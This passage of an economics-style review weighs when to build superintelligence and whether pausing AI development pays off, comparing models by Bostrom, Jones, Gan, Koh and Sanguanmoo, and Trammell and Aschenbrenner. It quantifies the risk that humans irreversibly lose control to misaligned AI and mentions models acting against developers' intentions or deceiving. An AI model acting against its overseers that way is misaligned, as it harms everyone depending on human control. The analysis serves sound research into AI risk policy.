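| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |

Discounting weakens the case for waiting in the 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, because it makes the distant future less important. It strengthens the case in the 2026 paper, where the distant future consists of the extra centuries that people hope to live, so caring less about those centuries reduces the loss from waiting.

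The result depends most on the assumption of 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 more years, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 6%. If the risk started at 20%, that would mean waiting almost 11 years instead of 8 months. People who are old or ill would still prefer an earlier launch than healthy young people would, because they have less time to wait.

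Critics find the conclusion repugnant. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI an abhorrent position in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter pointed out that Bostrom's formula treats certain death for 97% of people the same as a 97% chance of death for everyone, so it would justify killing 97% of humanity to give the rest very long lives. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as his overall view, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view. He also favours a short pause once the most advanced AI exists and safety researchers can study it directly.

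### Consumption against extinction

Jones's model, which a journal published in 2024, depends mainly on how much people gain from becoming richer. Suppose AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but has a probability δ of ending humanity in that year. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, since $250,000 is roughly six times average consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

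How fast wellbeing rises with consumption depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, which is 7 on a scale where an average American's wellbeing is 6. Even infinite wealth would then raise that person's wellbeing by only a sixth.

With growth of 10% and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people with a γ of 1 should use AI for 40 years. Their consumption would rise 55-fold, but the chance of extinction over that time would be one in three. People with a γ of 2 should stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative chance would be 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, neither group should use AI at all. Jones says he made up these risks for illustration.

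In a second version, all the danger comes when people first use AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking to get 10% growth instead of 2%.

| Curvature | AI doesn't extend life | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would raise the first figure only to 7.1%. Longer lives matter much more, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Caring more about the future then makes people more willing to take the risk, since later generations would also live longer.

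Jones mostly compares using AI with never using it, though he mentions that waiting until the risk falls may be better. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases where it wasn't before.

### How much safer would a two-year delay have to make AI?

The table compares these accounts using one hypothetical case, in which launching very advanced AI now has a 10% chance of killing everyone. It shows how much a two-year delay would have to reduce that risk to be worthwhile under each account's assumptions.

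| Account | Necessary reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| *Astronomical Waste*, no discounting | Less than a millionth |
| The same, discounting by 1% a year | 1.8 |
| Bostrom (2026), 1,400 more years of life | 4.5 |
| The same, 60 more years of life | 1.2 |
| Jones, γ = 1, growth of 10% | 1.1 |
| The same, γ = 2 | None |
| The same, γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate | 0.9 |

In the sixth row, launching later is better even if AI gets no safer, because the risk is already above the 4.9% that would be worth taking. At the other extreme, someone who cares only about people alive now and expects AI to let them live for many centuries should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk almost in half. In the remaining rows, apart from the first, the risk would have to fall from 10% to about 8% or 9%.

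## What would the extra time buy?

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it to learn something, and safety research has the same limits as other research. If researchers find the easy ideas first, each month of a pause adds less to safety than the month before.

Suppose launching very advanced AI today would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety research would halve that risk. If each further halving also takes a year, the risk falls to 2.5% after four years. If each halving takes twice as long as the last, reaching 2.5% takes 15 years. The first year removes 20 percentage points in both cases, so a short delay can be worthwhile even if nobody is close to solving the problem completely.

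Hiring more researchers isn't a full substitute for time. If λ is 0.5, twice as many safety researchers make only about 1.4 times as much progress in a year, because they duplicate some of each other's work. If ideas didn't get harder to find, the original researchers would make about twice as much progress in two years as in one.

Duplication may also be worse in safety research than in capability research. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of whether growth makes humanity safer, raised an argument by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that people can divide up the work of building unsafe AI more easily than the work of building safe AI. If λ were 0.6 for capability research and 0.3 for safety research, a tenfold rise in effort on both would speed up capability research fourfold but safety research only twofold. Safety would then fall further behind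 as AI took over the research, even if companies divided their resources fairly.

### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

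An Anthropic co-founder would use the time for alignment, testing, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants more time for public debate about how society should use AI.

Operational excellence is probably the easiest need to plan for. If a company knows that its test environments have security holes, engineers can fix them, and a few more months will almost certainly help. But nobody can schedule the discovery of a method for aligning a superintelligent AI. thezvi thinks Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, apart from their economic and social effects, but he doesn't expect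 that to remain true.

Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to agree on an international slowdown with China. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous", and still expects that research to take many years.

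Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, also doubts that research will be quick. He thinks a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them could easily take decades.

Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk must be. Amodei says a year or two could "greatly reduce" it, while Lifland wants it to be very small before anyone builds superintelligence. Both could be right about the research, since in the example with slowing progress, one year cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, but reducing it to 2.5% takes 15 years. They still disagree about policy, because Amodei also thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and Lifland reads him as saying that a slowdown in the United States alone would probably be enough.

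### State hazard and step hazard

Slowing AI development doesn't necessarily make it safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, explains why using Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world, since it could act against its developers' intentions in any of those months. Step hazard is the danger of each advance, when a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

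Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds both kinds of danger over the whole path from weaker to stronger AI. At each level of capability, he multiplies the monthly state hazard by the number of months spent there, then adds the step hazard of moving on. If the total is H, the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, for example, gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

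Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the advances from today's AI to some much more capable system add 0.20 to H. If companies make those advances in one year, H is 0.32 and the probability of catastrophe is 27%. If they take two years, H rises to 0.44 and the probability to 36%. The advances are just as dangerous as before, but people live with risky models for a year longer.

Slowing down helps in this example only if people use the time to reduce the average hazard by a little over a quarter. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues as long as people keep using existing models, and step hazard returns when development resumes. So unless a pause is permanent, it too helps only if people use the time to gain new safety knowledge.

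### Gan's model

Gan models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model rests on four relationships:

- Compute doubles every six months, whatever rules the company has to follow.
- The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives. It also rises tenfold over the period for the same compute, because better models are better at research.
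- Safety knowledge grows faster when safety research gets a larger share of compute, but with diminishing returns. Raising that share from the usual 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.
- Safety knowledge reduces the hazard of every later model by the same proportion.

The last one gives the monthly hazard as

hazard = (h + k · speed) · e^(−S)

where h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability, speed is how fast capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

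The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% probability that humans irreversibly lose control. Three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when models are strongest and improving fastest.

A government promises to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because by then a rival country might catch up.

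Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach it. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can satisfy both promises.

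### Learning first, then repeating the path

Gan's main policy begins with a year in which the company does only safety research while its compute quadruples. Without the delay, the company would have used half of its initial compute for capability research. After the delay, an eighth of its compute provides the same number of chips. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, that share lets the company follow the original path exactly, one year late, and leaves seven-eighths of its compute for safety research.

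The extra chips can go to safety research while capabilities grow at their old pace, which is a useful answer to the worry about overhang. But this depends on the rules after the pause, and a government that lifts all limits as soon as the pause ends loses most of the benefit.

The table compares two versions of the policy with full speed. The assumed productivity is the value Gan uses for the main scenario.

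| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| One year of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then some spare compute to customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The policy in the second and third rows fulfills both promises as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The policy in the last row is cheaper, but it exceeds the ceiling if productivity is at all below the assumed value.

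Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but the loss is only 13% because most of the five-year value comes at the end, after compute has grown about 1,000-fold. If money or chip factories limit that growth, as they probably will, the first years make up more of the total and the loss is larger. A company that served no customers for 30 months would also need someone else to pay for its chips, and the model doesn't include a source for that money.

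A hazard just below the ceiling of 0.0492 a month would still add up to a 77% probability of catastrophe over 30 months. The policies in the table have a much lower probability because their hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

### How productive is safety research?

These results depend on judgments, and Gan is clear that nobody has measured the inputs. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% and judged that a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk could cut it to 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce the difference, each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan therefore infers this key number from two opinions about the outcome.

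Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change how productive safety research must be in Gan's model, because he lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

The assumed productivity matters far more. Removing 8.3% of the hazard each month removes 64% in a year. In his work on the best time to launch superintelligence, Bostrom used 1% and 10% a year for illustration. If the starting risk is 10%, a two-year delay lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points at 1% a year, 1.9 points at 10% and 8.7 points at 64%. Under several of the accounts in the previous section, such a delay is justified only if it lowers the risk by one or two points. The delay would easily meet that threshold on Gan's figure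 but not on Bostrom's lower one.

Companies can report how much safety work they have done, but this doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe fell. Anthropic's staff fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its recent delay. That count measures activity, as patents do in the debate about ideas, and one serious flaw might matter more than thousands of small ones. Gan says Amodei's claim that better models have made safety research far more productive is a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on.

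Gan's model also assumes, optimistically, that this productivity doesn't decline. It includes diminishing returns to compute but not to ideas, so the sixth halving of the hazard is as easy as the first. If each halving took 25% longer than the one before, 5.8 halvings would take about 32 months instead of 17, even with all compute devoted to safety. Only 30 months are available, so the government couldn't keep both promises even at the assumed productivity. Capability research also gets harder, but that doesn't help here because the deadline depends on the rival.

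### When should the learning happen?

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a one-year pause is at the start. If companies move the compute they use to advance capabilities into safety research for that year and then follow the original path, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Later pauses protect less, because some of the danger has already passed and the models in use are more dangerous. From about month 17, even a short pause adds more danger than it removes.

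Amodei's argument about 2023 suggests instead that researchers should wait until models are good enough to learn from. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. The best time is still the start, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. If half of the knowledge also becomes obsolete along the way, the best time moves to the tenth month. Even then, waiting gains little, since the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%.

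A pause in 2023 would therefore have been a waste only if safety research was much less productive then, or if most of what people learned would have been useless for later models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies both. The model can't test this directly because its scenario begins with AI far more capable than 2023's. But the same reasoning should make people cautious about waiting for still better models to study. Someone who expects knowledge from today's models to carry over should want the extra time now.

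### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan also considers the worst case, in which safety research produces no useful knowledge. The table shows how several rules would change the probability of catastrophe in that case, compared with developing AI at full speed.

| Rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Capability research limited to 7.7% of compute | +5.4 |
| Companies do research with models 21 months old | +16.8 |
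| More compute for safety, taken only from customers | 0 |
| One-year pause at the start | −4.7 |

The first two rules make companies spend longer at dangerous levels of capability without learning how to make those levels safer. The rule about older models does the most harm because it slows progress mainly near the end, when state hazard is highest.

The pause lowers the risk because compute keeps growing while the company waits with a fairly harmless model, so the company moves through the dangerous levels faster when development resumes. Waiting adds about 0.03 to H, and the faster passage subtracts 0.20. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because by then waiting is too dangerous.

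So overhang makes the world safer in this case, which is hard to accept. The result depends on a given advance being equally dangerous at any speed. If companies make more mistakes when they hurry, or if people need time to notice warning signs, a burst of progress could be much more dangerous than Gan's calculation implies.

Safety research probably helps, but it may be much less productive than Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, staying below the ceiling would delay AI by 25 months, and at a quarter of it by 52 months. Both delays are far longer than the US lead. The delay from a compute cap doesn't depend on how productive safety research is, but the remaining danger does. Regulators can fix either the level of danger or the length of the delay in advance, but they can promise both only if they know safety research is productive enough.

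### Learning by waiting and by doing

With extra time, people can also learn whether a technology is dangerous. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how society should adopt a new technology while still learning about its harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe that model as learning by waiting, in which information arrives as time passes. They contrast it with learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by using more of it.

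An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a technology will bring a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 300 if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 20%, and nobody can undo the technology's introduction. Introducing it fully now has an expected value of 20. Waiting a year would reduce the gain by 5%. If the year revealed whether the technology is dangerous, society could reject it if it is, and the expected value would rise to 76. If the year revealed nothing, the expected value would fall to 16.

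Suppose instead that people can learn the truth only by using the technology. They could introduce a tenth of it now and the rest a year later if all goes well. The expected value is then about 70, because a small trial limits the loss to 30. A full pause would be a mistake here, while a gradual introduction would be much better than either extreme. (The example assumes that a small trial does only a tenth of the damage, which may be false for AI that can copy itself.)

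Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse what it has done. The company may know more than the regulator about the dangers. It also has more reason to take risks, because it either suffers less than society if things go wrong or gains more if they go well.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out, using only the information it has, how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in direct control. That path caps how fast the company may go, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns.

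No other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the company knows and however much risk it likes. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would have chosen itself, which the cap allows. If the company knows more, it might stay below the cap because it expects bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this caution can only help society. Intuitively, society has even more reason to be careful than a company that likes risk.

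Other rules can offer the same guarantee, but when the number of technology levels is limited, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. That makes it more credible, since companies can't hope to get a more favourable rule later by changing their behaviour now.

The result supports limits that adapt to evidence more strongly than it supports fixed limits. A waiting period fixed at 60 days isn't adaptive, but Amodei's version is closer because an agency could extend it substantially. A compute cap could also be adaptive if the government revised it as evidence came in.

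However, the best possible guarantee can still be a poor one, because if the regulator knows very little, even its best path may be dangerous. The model also has only one company, so it doesn't show what to do when a foreign rival ignores the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo say the model can include research that makes a dangerous technology safe over time. Such research gives society a second reason to wait, especially if harm becomes harder to prevent as the technology spreads.

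Karnofsky makes a related argument about safety practices. He thinks AI companies should adopt rough commitments early, see where they fail, and keep revising them, much as they develop their products. Some problems with safeguards appear only when staff use them on new models, so companies could learn more under pacing than under a full pause. During a pause, they could still practise on the models they have.

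### Could faster growth be safer?

Slower progress could increase the total danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if humanity already has technologies that could destroy it, staying at the current level of technology isn't safe. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year until people develop good protection, which takes 50 years at the present pace. The probability of a catastrophe in that time is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, protection arrives in 25 years and the probability falls to 4.9%. This is state hazard again, but applied to all technology over the very long run.

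Growth also makes people willing to spend more on safety, for the same reason as in Charles Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect risk to rise and then fall as societies grow rich, a pattern they compare to the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) summarizes this as "growth builds its own seatbelts", provided that policymakers respond rationally. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

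Their argument assumes that safety policy keeps up. They show how it can fail with an example in which hazard equals the level of technology, A, multiplied by a policy factor that falls over time:

hazard = A · (1 + t)^(−2)

Policy improves on a fixed schedule here, however fast technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and humanity survives with a probability of about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero, because safety doesn't speed up with technology. This is close to Amodei's worry that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

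The argument can also fail if the danger comes from the advances themselves. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means disaster. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't make it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by letting the hazard at any moment rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). At ζ = 1, speed has no direct effect on the total danger of a given set of advances. At ζ = 2, making the same advances twice as fast doubles the danger, because running risky experiments at the same time is worse than running them one after another. Slowing down would then reduce the danger even without new safety knowledge, unless slower growth made people spend less on safety.

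The argument is also limited to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call "sector-neutral" growth, in which all technologies speed up together. A pause in frontier AI holds back only one technology, so it delays protection only as far as that protection depends on better AI. The general case for growth is therefore a weak argument against a short AI pause, but a stronger one against holding back all technology for a very long time.

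The size of the other risks also matters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%, while adding only 0.0001% of risk from natural causes such as asteroids. It concludes that nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics don't add enough risk to reverse the result, but it leaves engineered pandemics off that list, and they might be the best reason to want powerful AI sooner. Even if all other risks came to 0.2% a year, as in the example above, a year's delay would lower the total risk if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.2 percentage points.
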